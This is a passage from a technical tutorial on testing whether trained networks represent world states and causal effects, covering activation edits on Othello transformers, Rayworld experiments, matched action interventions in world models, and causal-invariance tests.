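The experimenter can detect this by repeating the edit while holding the backup at 0.3. The total then falls by the full 2.0. But holding later components fixed can also stop a change from propagating normally, so it's best to report both results. The result with everything free to respond shows what the network predicts after the edit, and the result with the backup held fixed shows how much the edited component contributed.

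A transformer can also undo a value edit by recomputing the value from its input. If the experimenter sets pressure to low but the original measurements remain available, a later layer may compute the original pressure again. Readouts at successive layers would show the value returning to what it was before the edit. Repeating the edit at later layers can prevent this, but each added edit increases the risk of supplying the answer directly.

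Some compensation is correct because the environment itself compensates, as a thermostat does when the temperature falls, so the experimenter should check whether the simulator shows the same recovery before attributing it to self-repair.

### Controls for an edit

| Control | Procedure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Make an edit of the same size in a random direction. For a learned edit, also repeat the training on an untrained network. | A similar effect means that the result does not depend on what the network learned about the variable. |
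| Wrong target | Edit an unrelated variable or object in the same way. | A similar effect means that the edit is not specific. |
| Whole-state patch | Copy all activations at the site from a run with the intended value. | A much smaller effect than the learned edit's suggests that training inflated the latter. |
| Natural range | Compare the edited activations with those from real inputs, in every direction. | A large distance means that the effect may come from a pathway the network does not normally use. |
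| Held-out edits | Test states, values and effects that played no part in fitting the edit. | A sharp drop in success means that the edit or alignment map fits only its training cases. |

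## Editing into states that no legal history reaches

If an experimenter edits the represented state into one that no legal history produces, a lookup table from histories to predictions has no entry for it. Correct predictions for the edited state are therefore evidence that the network computes its output from the state.

In Othello, turning over one disc on a board from a real game often produces a board that no legal game can reach. The legal moves on it are still well defined, because they depend only on where the discs are, their colours and whose turn it is.

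This test does not rule out two rival explanations. A network that only tracks the board state can pass without encoding which discs the next move would turn over, because the test covers only a single step. A network that relies on local rules can also pass if each rule applies to a part of the board that resembles what the network saw in training.

### The first Othello experiments

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, and its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases. To check for memorisation, they trained another network on games in which one of the four possible opening moves was left out, which removes a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

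They then edited one disc at a time, using gradient descent to change the activations at the latest move until a nonlinear readout classified the disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the edit in each of the last five layers so that later layers could not undo it.

The score compares the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves. It counts the illegal moves in the network's list and the legal moves missing from it, so each wrong move counts twice.

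| Edited boards | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |

An average of 0.06 means about one wrong move in 33 boards. The search for the edit used only the readout's description of the board as its target, so it could not fit the legal moves directly. The low error is therefore strong evidence against a history table.

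A linear readout of discs as black or white was wrong more than 20% of the time, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear readout of the same network was up to 99.6% accurate when each disc was labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These labels suit the network's task because it predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rules are the same for each.

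A much simpler edit, adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, cut the average errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Every move adds a disc to the board, so no history of the same length ends on a board with one disc missing.

### Depth and local rules

Edits to the same variable can work in one layer and fail in another. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) edited one layer at a time, changing the represented board to the one a different last move would have produced. The edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers did not change the predicted moves, although a linear readout of the board was 99.5% accurate there.

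Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. One with a single layer and attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear readout could recover much of the board from one-layer networks, but editing that board representation didn't change their predictions in the expected way. A network with four layers and one attention head responded to edits much like the eight-layer network.

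Brodjian and colleagues found a likely reason for the failures in late layers. They blocked the later layers of their own eight-layer Othello network from accessing earlier positions in the move list. Blocking the last two layers raised the loss per move by only 0.013, blocking the last three raised it by 0.076, and blocking the last four raised it by more than 0.258. The network therefore seems to assemble the board by about the fifth layer and then compute the legal moves from it, so a later edit would change a board that the network has already used.

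The network does not rely only on its represented board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the represented board in 1,000 positions from the second half of the game reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may use a shortcut first and correct the result with the board later.

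In 2024, researchers traced the network's computation and found many local rules. One applies when a player takes square A4 while the two squares beside it are occupied. It shifts the network's representation of the discs on that row towards the opponent's colour. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. There are 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. For about three quarters of them, the researchers found neurons in three of the later layers that detected groups of these patterns almost perfectly. They could not rule out that the network also contained a more general algorithm. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a neuron from the same research. This neuron fires when a move encloses an opponent's disc, and it updates the represented board.

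A board may be impossible as a whole even though every line of discs on it occurs in some legal game. A network with a separate rule for each line would then predict the right moves, so success on that board would not show that it had learned anything more general. To test for more general learning, an experimenter could keep certain line patterns out of the training games and then create them by editing. Even then, a complete set of correct local rules would give the right answer on every board, because the rules of Othello concern lines of discs.

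### The same network under different rules

Brodjian and colleagues trained networks on four versions of Othello to find out which features of a world make its state editable. They varied two rules, where a player may place a disc and whether enclosed discs change colour, and kept the architecture, training procedure and scoring fixed. Under the simpler placement rule, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour.

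They compared three ways of editing:

- **Linear steering** makes the smallest change to the activations that moves a linear readout towards the new state.
- **Gradient steering** takes 100 small steps that bring a nonlinear readout closer to the new state, and repeats this in later layers.
- **The inverse map** is a small network trained in the opposite direction from a readout. It receives the simulator's state and predicts the activations, and the experimenter overwrites one layer at the latest position with its prediction.

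The inverse map can show that a network is controllable even if a readout's directions have no effect. None of the three methods uses the correct output for an edited state during fitting.

Two scores measure the result. Let d₀ be the distance between the edited prediction and the correct output for the original world, and d₁ its distance from the correct output for the edited world. Both distances cover only the part of the output that the edit should change. Then

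edit index = (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + d₁)

The second score covers the whole output. Let E₀ be the error of the network's unedited prediction, measured against the edited world, and E₁ the error after the edit. Then

edit fidelity = 1 − E₁ / E₀

For example, distances of 0.9 and 0.1 give an edit index of 0.8. If the whole-output error falls from 0.5 to 0.2, edit fidelity is 0.6. An edit passes if its index is at least 0.4 and its fidelity is at least 0.25.

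The table gives the skill of a linear readout of the board and the edit index of each method.

| Placement rule | Discs change colour | Readout of move list | Readout of network | Linear steering | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Simpler | Yes | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Simpler | No | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
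| Standard | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

All three methods pass in standard Othello. Only the inverse map passes with the simpler placement rule, and none of the methods passes without colour changes. Yet the board is easiest to read in those two versions, both from the network and from the move list. In standard Othello, each colour change can depend on many earlier moves, so it is more useful for the network to compute the board once and use it for every prediction.

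### Reachable and unreachable boards

To test whether edits were harder when the resulting board was unreachable, Brodjian and colleagues searched exhaustively for a legal game ending on each edited board with the same player to move. In standard Othello, they found one for 441 boards, proved that none existed for 555 and left four undecided. The three methods scored between +0.79 and +0.84 on reachable and unreachable boards alike, which agrees with the 2022 result. In the version with the simpler placement rule and colour changes, the inverse map scored +0.78 on reachable boards and +0.61 on unreachable ones.

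In the versions without colour changes, turning over a single disc always produces an unreachable board, because the number of moves fixes how many discs of each colour there are. The failures in those versions might therefore have happened only because the boards were unreachable. To check this, the researchers swapped the colours of two discs, which keeps both totals the same. With the simpler placement rule, the inverse map then scored +0.88 on reachable boards and +0.65 on unreachable ones. However, its fidelity on the unreachable boards was only 0.08, so it damaged the rest of the prediction.

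Another experiment suggests that unreachable boards were not the problem, despite the previous result. When the researchers fitted the inverse map only to positions after 20 moves, its index for single-disc edits at that stage rose to +0.86, even though no game could reach those boards. The same map scored +0.73 after 16 moves but failed after 19 and 21 moves, when the other player is about to move. The network could therefore respond correctly to these unreachable boards, but only an inverse map fitted to one stage of the game could write them in a form the network could use. If an edit fails, the experimenter should try fitting the editor to a narrower set of positions before concluding that the network lacks the state.

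### States for which training does not settle the answer

In the version with standard placement and no colour changes, a disc's square always determines its colour. Two rules for finding legal moves fit all the training games equally well:

- Look at the colour of each disc on the board.
- Ignore the disc's colour and use the one that always occurs on its square.

The rules disagree only when someone changes a disc to a colour it never has on that square. The legal moves may then change under the first rule but stay the same under the second. The simulator uses the first rule and counts predictions that follow the second as wrong, but nothing in training favours either rule. The edit indices near −0.95 mean that the predictions barely changed, as the second rule would imply, so they are poor evidence that the network failed to learn the game.

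In standard Othello, most squares hold a black disc in some positions and a white disc in others, so a network can learn what each colour does on a square and apply this to an arrangement that never occurs. Before editing into an unreachable state, the experimenter should look for two simple rules that agree on every legal history but disagree about the new state. If such rules exist, the result can show how the network extends its training, but not whether it learned the right rule.

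A network can sometimes handle an edit that breaks a regularity in all its training data. In one version of Rayworld, a world of two discs seen through a row of rays, the discs always moved as a rigid pair during training. The edit moved only one disc. The inverse map still passed, with an index of +0.41 and a fidelity of 0.30, compared with +0.59 and 0.66 when the discs moved independently. Training had still shown the network what each disc looks like in many places.

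### A successful edit that writes the next picture

Rayworld also shows that an edit can succeed even though the network may not represent the state the experimenter has in mind. In the standard version, linear steering had an edit index of −0.10 and gradient steering had one of −0.16. When the steering strength moved the linear readout exactly to the disc's new position, the predicted picture hardly changed. But the inverse map, which received the same positions and velocities, passed in every version Brodjian and colleagues tested.

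To find out what the inverse map was writing, they sent the activations from each layer directly to the network's output stage. A rough version of the next picture appeared after the third layer, and most of the picture was there after the fifth. The inverse map began to work well at about the same depth, and it succeeds by writing a partly finished picture. They suggest that the network shifts its recent pictures and gradually refines the result into the next one, without first working out the discs' positions in two dimensions.

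The inverse map may therefore contain the information about which rays a disc at a given position would light up. In one control, the researchers trained a separate network of the same size to draw the next picture from the simulator's state. Its pictures had an edit index of +0.61 and a fidelity of 0.66, almost the same as the scores after an inverse-map edit. So the inverse-map scores alone can't show that the main network encodes how position determines the picture.

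The inverse map did more than replace the latest input. Replacing only the last picture with the correct edited one gave an index of −0.09, and reaching +0.63 required replacing three. Copying the activations from a run with a complete altered history gave +0.91. The network can therefore respond almost perfectly to a moved disc, but these results don't show whether it uses a represented position to do so.

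Steering worked better when the readout described the discs by their appearance. In a version with eight rays, gradient steering scored +0.59 when the readout grouped together all positions that light the same rays, compared with −0.07 for exact positions and +0.35 to +0.39 for evenly spaced grids. The evenly spaced grids were easier to edit than exact positions, even though they were harder to read from the network. This fits the suggestion that the network works mainly with pictures.

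A Rayworld network that received and predicted whole pictures as tokens, as the Othello network does with moves, gave the same pattern of results. The difference from Othello therefore does not come from the form of the input.

### Preparing for an unknown viewpoint

Steering the discs' exact positions became easier when Brodjian and colleagues trained the network to prepare for a viewpoint it did not yet know. With eight rays, both steering methods improved enough to pass. With 128 rays, they improved to only +0.20 and +0.14, well short of the threshold. The inverse map worked in this network only when the researchers wrote it into several layers at once, but its index then reached +0.84.

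Having several viewpoints was not enough to make steering work. In another version, the network received pictures from five fixed viewpoints at every step. A linear readout recovered the positions and velocities with a skill of 0.98, but linear steering scored +0.02 and gradient steering −0.10. The views the network had to predict were always fixed in advance, so it could continue each picture separately.

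An experimenter can use the same idea after training to tell a represented state from a partly finished picture, by making the edit first and then choosing what to predict from it. A picture prepared for one viewpoint should then give wrong predictions for the others.

### After the first step

The edit scores so far cover only the next prediction. In standard Rayworld, Brodjian and colleagues followed 32 inverse-map edits for longer. The average index fell from +0.61 at first to −0.63 one step later, because the network had gone back to predicting the disc's original path. All but one of the pictures in its input still showed the disc on that path.

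They could make the edit last by rewriting the history. Starting from the moved disc, they calculated where it would have been at each earlier step and used the inverse map to write these states into the network one after another. The network's own predictions became the new history. In the examples they show, the disc continued from its new position for 15 steps. This works because motion in Rayworld is easy to reverse, but an unreachable Othello board has no legal history to reconstruct.

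Nanda and colleagues found that a linear readout can identify the discs that the latest move flipped in Othello. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the average number of errors, measured against the board without that flip, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. This suggests that the network uses information about the latest change. It doesn't show that the network would flip the right discs if someone edited the board and then made another move. To test that, an experimenter would have to keep the edited board in place, feed in a move and compare the next represented board with the simulator's.

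### Different histories that lead to the same state

An experimenter can also test whether a network computes from the state without any editing. If two histories lead to the same state, the network should treat the same continuations as legal after both. If they lead to different states, it should usually treat some continuation as legal after only one of them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned these two requirements into tests.

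They use continuations of several moves because the next move alone may provide very little information. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the game and gives every column the same probability predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states. Telling two states apart may require continuing until a column is full in one but not the other. The same problem affects edits. Brodjian and colleagues excluded Othello edits that left the legal moves unchanged, so their scores don't cover edits that would change the legal moves only later in the game.

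A network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in the continuation more than a set probability. The first test compares two histories that end in the same state, and the network gets a full score only if it accepts the same continuations after both. The second test compares histories that end in different states. It finds the shortest continuations that distinguish them and measures how many of these the network accepts after one history but not the other.

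Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the Othello networks from 2022. The network trained on random games did well. The one trained on championship games accepted different continuations after most pairs of openings that led to the same board. It also failed as soon as they replaced some of its moves with other legal moves, while the network trained on random games continued almost perfectly. The two networks had looked similar in ordinary checks of legal moves and board readouts.

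They also trained networks on directions for journeys through Manhattan. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Readout of current intersection | Same state treated alike | Distinguishing continuations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
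| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network could tell different states apart, but half the time it treated the same state differently depending on the route taken to reach it. The test results also matched a practical weakness in the shortest-route network. Without detours, 99% of its routes were valid, but only 6% were valid when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

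These tests can reveal a history table, and the longer continuations give some evidence about how the network updates the state. But every move in a continuation is a new input, so a state tracker can pass by recomputing the state correctly each time. The results also depend on the probability threshold for accepting a continuation.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid that threshold by searching for legal chess games after which a network's chosen move is illegal. For a network trained on 16 million human games, their strongest search found such games from about 38% of familiar openings and 86% of random 60-move openings. They also found little connection between the board readout and the predicted move, but they read the board only from the last layer. In Othello, edits to the last layer have no effect even in a network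 that uses the board in earlier layers.

### Illegal moves in the input

Cao and colleagues edited the input, replacing one move in an Othello game with an illegal one, and examined the activations at that position. They used three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, failing to enclose an opponent's disc, and making a move that only the other player could make.

Given a random legal move and a random illegal one, a linear readout picked out the illegal move 94% of the time. A second method, which used no labels, measured how far the activations moved between successive turns, since they tend to move less than usual after an illegal move. It picked out the illegal move about 68% of the time. First converting the activations into features found by a separate network raised this to 75%.

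The network gives illegal moves very low probability, but the activations must encode more than how unexpected a move was, because another readout distinguished legal moves and the three kinds of violation with 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. This evidence is correlational, and Cao and colleagues leave open whether pushing the activations towards one kind of violation would change the network's later predictions.

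## Comparing predicted effects of actions with measured ones

An experimenter can also test the target claim without editing the activations directly, by feeding different actions through the network's ordinary input and comparing the predicted outcomes with the real ones. Planning software queries a network in the same way.

### The same start, two actions

The design is a matched intervention:

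1. Save the simulator's full state.
2. Run the simulator from that state under action a, then restore the state and run it under action b. Record the variable of interest, Y, at the end of each run.
3. Give the network the history that led to the saved state, and let it predict the outcome of each action.
4. Subtract. The real effect is d = Y(a) − Y(b), and the predicted effect is d̂ = Ŷ(a) − Ŷ(b).

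In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) score the prediction as |d̂ − d| / |d|, where d̂ is the predicted effect of the action and d is the measured effect. An exact prediction scores 0 and a network that ignores the action scores 1, so a score above 1 is worse than ignoring the action.

If both runs use the same random numbers, the difference between them shows what the other action would have done in that run, which is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a network trained on ordinary records can't predict such counterfactuals on its own, because the records never show two actions under the same hidden disturbance. A fair test of interventional structure therefore averages the real difference over many random draws.

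Exact resets are possible only in simulation. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest approximating them on real robots with carefully arranged tabletop scenes. They also warn about networks trained on videos of people, where another program has to infer the actions from the images. An error in the predicted effect may then come from the inferred action rather than the network.

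### Accurate forecasts with wrong effects

Suppose a cart's speed after one second averages 10.2 m/s with the throttle open and 10.0 m/s with it closed, and varies between starting states with a standard deviation of 3 m/s. Three hypothetical networks make the following forecasts, each with the same errors from every starting state.

| | Open throttle | Closed throttle | R² of forecasts | Effect of opening | Effect score |
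|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 10.2 | 10.0 | – | +0.2 | – |
| Network A | 10.0 | 10.1 | 0.997 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| Network B | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.999 | 0 | 1 |
| Network C | 11.2 | 11.0 | 0.89 | +0.2 | 0 |

Network A's speed forecasts are accurate to within 2%, but it gets the throttle's effect backwards, so a planner using it to go faster would close the throttle. Network B's forecasts are the most accurate, but they don't depend on the throttle. Most of the variation in speed comes from the starting state, so a network can forecast well by predicting that the cart will carry on roughly as before. Subtracting the outcomes of two throttle settings from the same starting state removes the variation that this prediction captures.

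Subtracting one forecast from the other also removes any error they share, so network C gets a perfect score even though its forecasts are always wrong by 1 m/s. Experimenters should therefore report the forecast error as well, and they should also keep the sign of the effect. One of the measures that Yu and colleagues propose compares only the size of the difference between two actions, and network A would score better on it than network B.

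*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a related failure in a simulated robot arm. For a recorded movement, the researchers searched for a different action that gave the network a lower prediction error than the action that had produced the movement. When they executed both actions from the same start, the substitute left the arm farther from the recorded outcome, so a planner that minimises the network's error would have chosen the worse action.

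### Vakalis's three gates

Vakalis checks the readout before she interprets a predicted effect, so her audit has three gates:

- **Current value.** The readout has to recover the variable from activations computed on real observations at the start.
- **Real effect.** The simulator executes both actions, and the network encodes the real frames at the end of each run. The difference between the two readouts has to match the real effect to some extent.
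- **Predicted effect.** The network now predicts the later activations itself, without seeing those frames. The same readout converts them into a predicted effect.

She compares the predicted effect with a prediction of no effect and with the readout's result on the real final frames. That result shows how well the network could have done with this readout.

Vakalis's experiment on Cheetah, a simulated running animal, used LeWorldModel, a network that learns to predict its own next activations. The variable was the speed of the animal's torso after five steps. Each group of runs included six comparisons between motor commands from each of three starting states. Vakalis repeated the test with PreJEPA, which predicts the activations of a fixed image network, and with LeWorldModel on Finger Spin, where a simulated finger turns a hinged object. The table gives R² for each gate.

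| Task and network | Current value | Real effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.579 to 0.609 | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 versions) | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.539 to 0.555 | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287 and 0.367 |

LeWorldModel failed on Cheetah even though its predictions depended on the commands. Across all its activations, the predicted change pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 means identical directions. But the part of the predicted change that the speed readout uses was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

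If R² is defined so that predicting no effect scores 0, then predicted effects that are uncorrelated with the real ones and g times as large have an R² of −g². For g between 1.7 and 2.6, R² ranges from −2.9 to −6.8, which covers the measured range.

A predicted change in activations can point in nearly the right direction overall but still give the wrong effect, and comparing only whole activation vectors can miss this error. Suppose the real change in two activations is (10, 1) and the predicted change is (10, −2). The cosine between them is 0.96, but a readout that uses only the second activation gives a predicted effect with the wrong sign and twice the real size.

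PreJEPA failed differently, by predicting effects close to zero. On Finger Spin, one version of LeWorldModel did worse than predicting no effect, while the other two got part of the effect right. All eleven networks in the table did reliably worse than the readout did on real final frames, but whether a network failed severely depended on its type, the task and the random start of training.

The Cheetah result has a weakness in its middle gate because the readout measured the real effects poorly, capturing at most a fifth of their variance. Vakalis also fitted the readout to activations from real frames, so it may work less well on predicted activations if the network encodes the same speed differently in them. The Finger Spin result is more secure because the readout captured about three quarters of the variance in the real effects.

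In a separate audit of TD-MPC2 networks, which learn to control simulated bodies, the readout could not resolve the real effects, so Vakalis drew no conclusion about the predicted ones. Without the middle gate, she might have counted these networks as failures.

### Effects too small to see

The real effect of an action may not appear in the network's input. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (Subramanian, 2026) simulated a soft object made of particles, which the network saw as 64 × 64 images. It ran copies of the same simulator state forward under two different forces. The particles always ended up in different places, but in 41.5% of 3,000 pairs the two images after one step were identical, so no network could have learned the effect from them.

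He then tested two trained networks on the 579 pairs with the clearest visible differences. For each pair, he measured the distance between the network's activations for the two real images and the distance between its two predictions. The median ratio of the squared distances, predicted to real, was 0.0051 for one network and 0.0217 for the other, so the predictions differed by about 7% and 15% as much as the activations for the real images did.

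As a control, Subramanian kept the action the same and shifted the represented starting state by the same distance as the real effect. The squared change in the prediction was 190 and 53 times larger than when he changed the action. The networks' predictions could therefore respond to a change, but they responded only slightly to the action. He measured only the size of the response, so even the small response to the action could have been in the wrong direction.

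### Accurate predictions of reward

Networks for planning often learn to predict reward, a number that measures how well the task is going, but they can predict it accurately and still mispredict other effects of actions. Vakalis tested five sizes of TD-MPC2 in the Cheetah environment. All five predicted reward with small error, between 0.03 and 0.09, but they differed widely in how well they predicted other task variables under given actions. Networks with larger errors on those variables earned less reward when they planned (a rank correlation of −0.90). The largest network was among the best at predicting reward and the worst at predicting the task variables, and its planning collapsed. These results suggest a pattern but don't establish it, because they come from only five networks, trained with one recipe on one task.

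Training on reward did not guarantee accurate predictions either. LeWorldModel, which was trained without reward, had less than half the error of the reward-trained TD-MPC2 on the shared task variables (0.38 against 0.84). The two networks also receive different inputs, so the difference in error may not be due to reward.

This is the same LeWorldModel family that did badly on the effects of motor commands. The two results are compatible because the 0.38 measures errors in predicted outcomes, while the matched test measures errors in predicted differences between outcomes. A network can do fairly well on the first and fail on the second, as network A does in the cart example.

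### Training on paired branches

If a network learns the effects of actions poorly from ordinary training, training it directly on those effects might help. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi did this with their paired simulator runs, where the reference action was usually to do nothing. They trained the network to match the difference between the two futures as well as each future on its own. Their control network received the same runs as separate examples, so any advantage had to come from the comparison, not from extra data.

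They first tested this on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block, by training an existing LeWorldModel further on 10,000 pairs. The error in predicted effects, measured in the activations, was 28.4% lower than the control's, and 11.2% lower on 5,000 new pairs with actions drawn separately from those of an expert. But when they converted the activations into movements of the block, the advantage disappeared for the new pairs in which the block moved. Training on natural sequences of expert actions lowered the error in the block's movement by 13.5% on other natural sequences. The benefit therefore depended on how closely the test actions resembled those in training.

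The second environment had a robot finger pushing a block. With altered mass and friction, the new training lowered the error in predicted effects by about 20%, but networks trained this way from scratch had errors more than 50% larger in their ordinary forecasts. Adding the new training to an already trained network avoided that increase and still lowered the error in effects by 13%. The way an experimenter chooses the pairs can also reveal their labels. In the first version of this benchmark, the researchers could predict a pair's label from the sampling procedure alone, with a score of 0.834 where chance gives 0.5, so they had to rebuild the benchmark.

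*UWM-JEPA* (2026) similarly uses simulator runs with newly sampled actions as training targets. After training, the part of the prediction that depended on the action was as large as the part that did not.

Resani and Shi also asked whether a network can learn where an action enters a system. They built a world of four objects in a ring, each of which passes a push on to the next, plus three irrelevant variables. A network trained on which variable responds immediately identified the object that the action had hit in 99.95% of cases. A network required only to select a single variable picked an irrelevant one every time. The network with the lowest errors in forecasts and predicted effects had no component that identified the object, so accurately predicting effects doesn't show that a network separates an action's direct target from its later consequences.

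The order in which the objects responded also revealed the ring, but only if the observations were frequent enough. If a push travels two steps between observations, a chain from A to B to C looks the same as A pushing both B and C.

### Language models and opposite associations

A language model receives actions as text. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun tested whether small transformers could predict how setting X changes Y in worlds where X's association with Y has the opposite sign from its effect on Y. In these worlds, a hidden cause raises X and lowers Y, so high X usually occurs with low Y, even though raising X from outside raises Y. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

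Before each question, the network received at least four records from the world. Some were observations, and others gave the results of setting X to some value. Xun trained a separate network for each type of context, had each one predict Y at five settings of X in 50 new worlds, and fitted a line to the predictions.

| Records in the context | Right direction | Nearly flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
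| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The 29 reversals in the first row are weak evidence of a fault, because observations alone don't determine the effect when there is a hidden cause. Networks in the second row received relevant evidence, but their predictions often followed the association anyway.

Xun then removed the observations from the second network's context without retraining it. Its predicted slope rose from −0.09 to 0.56 times the true slope, and it got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. Doubling the number of interventional records while keeping the observations did not help. In another test, on 37 worlds, the number of worlds where the predicted direction was right fell from 31 with one observation in the context to 22 with two and 17 with four. The network had learned to use interventional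 records, but observations from the same world interfered.

Chance could explain the four reversals in the last row. Even a perfect method of fitting a line to four noisy records gets the direction wrong 26% of the time. Xun reduced this error rate to 9% by averaging the answers over eight sets of records, and 4 out of 50 is close to that rate.

The 41 successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because raising X raised Y in all 50 worlds and a network that always predicted a rise would have scored 50. Xun found evidence of such a bias using CLadder, a collection of causal questions that includes negative effects. When the true effect was negative, networks trained with interventional records still predicted a positive one 96.3% of the time.

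After retraining with positive and negative effects in random order, the network that received only interventions predicted 0.74 times the true slope in worlds like those in training. This is better evidence that it had learned to infer the direction of an effect from the records, but on CLadder it still tended to predict positive effects. A good test set should contain both positive and negative effects, so that a network can't do well by always giving the same answer.

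### Worlds with known graphs

*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (ICLR 2026) provides knowledge of the world through training instead of in the model's context. The researchers generated worlds with a known causal graph and rules such as "C is true if A and B are true", turned samples from these worlds into text, and further trained language models on it. They then asked the models for simple predictions, associations and the effects of interventions.

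The models learned individual rules and coped with shifted conditions if training had included some examples of those conditions. But they struggled to combine rules into new causal chains and to apply what they had learned to related tasks. The researchers conclude that the models had absorbed local causal information without forming an accurate model of the whole world. The results fit the local-rules explanation, but they would also be expected if the models store each rule correctly but cannot apply several in a row. The models' answers alone do not distinguish these explanations.

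### Other reasons for a correct prediction

A language model can answer a question about smoking and cancer correctly because its training text states the answer. *Caliper* (2026) tests for this by replacing the variable names in causal questions with placeholders while keeping the graph and probabilities the same. Across nine models and three benchmarks, accuracy was lower with placeholders in 39 of 40 comparisons. The questions require the same reasoning in both versions, though some of the loss may occur because placeholders make the text harder to follow. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues found that language models reading a story may infer causes from the order of events or rely on remembered facts instead of the story. Invented worlds avoid the problem of remembered facts if their variables have no familiar names.

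If the test uses the same interventions as the training data, a network can pass by remembering their results. Butkus and Kriegeskorte guarded against this by holding out whole causal models. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) goes further by requiring a system to write the rule for every variable as a small program, then running the program under interventions the system has not seen. This tests the rules themselves, but a model that can write rules on request might not use them when it makes ordinary predictions.

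Testing a model on a narrow range of actions can hide errors in its predictions of their effects. Gaggar and colleagues retrained the part of TD-MPC2 that predicts the next state, once on 100,000 steps of expert behaviour and once on expert behaviour with random noise added. The two versions forecast the state about equally well. But when the researchers changed the action slightly, the version trained with noise predicted the effect about 16% more accurately when pushing a cube and 48% more accurately when inserting a peg. A test using only expert actions would not have revealed this difference.

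Planners make this worse because they search for the action the network rates highest, which may be one whose effect it predicts wrongly. Yu and colleagues recommend executing the actions a planner selects and measuring how far the real reward falls short of the predicted one. Among roughly forty studies of networks for decision-making, they found essentially none that reported this gap. The network's own uncertainty doesn't reliably indicate its errors. In Vakalis's experiments with PreJEPA, disagreement among five versions of the network correlated with the size of their errors for actions like those in training (rank correlation 0.68), but not for random actions (0.03).

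Finally, correct predictions don't show where in the network the knowledge is. A network that relies on local rules could predict the same effects as one that represents the variables and their links. To learn more, an experimenter has to combine matched interventions with edits to the network's activations. Xun did this by copying activations from a run with the observations set to zero. Copying early-layer activations at the observation positions restored the suppressed slope almost completely, while copying last-layer activations did nothing. This shows where the observations interfere, but Xun's search for a small set of components responsible for the interference failed.

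## Testing across changed environments

An observational model predicts well as long as the associations it has stored still hold. An experimenter can detect such a model by changing the environment to break some of those associations while preserving the causal link of interest.

### Why causal mechanisms stay fixed

An intervention replaces only the equation of the variable it acts on, so the probability of a variable given all its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on any of the other variables. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) build a method on this invariance in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The variable's probability given something else, such as another effect of the same cause, may change under the same interventions.

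Suppose the barometer wears out, and the probability of a low reading under normal pressure rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Low readings now occur with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, and

P(storm | low reading) = (0.27 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.1) / 0.62 = 0.40

This probability was 0.66 before. P(storm | low pressure) is still 0.8, because nothing has happened to the weather. Other changes have other effects:

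| What changes | P(storm) | P(storm given low reading) | P(storm given low pressure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| False low readings rise from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Low pressure becomes more common, from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Someone repaints the weather station | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Low pressure causes fewer storms, 0.4 instead of 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

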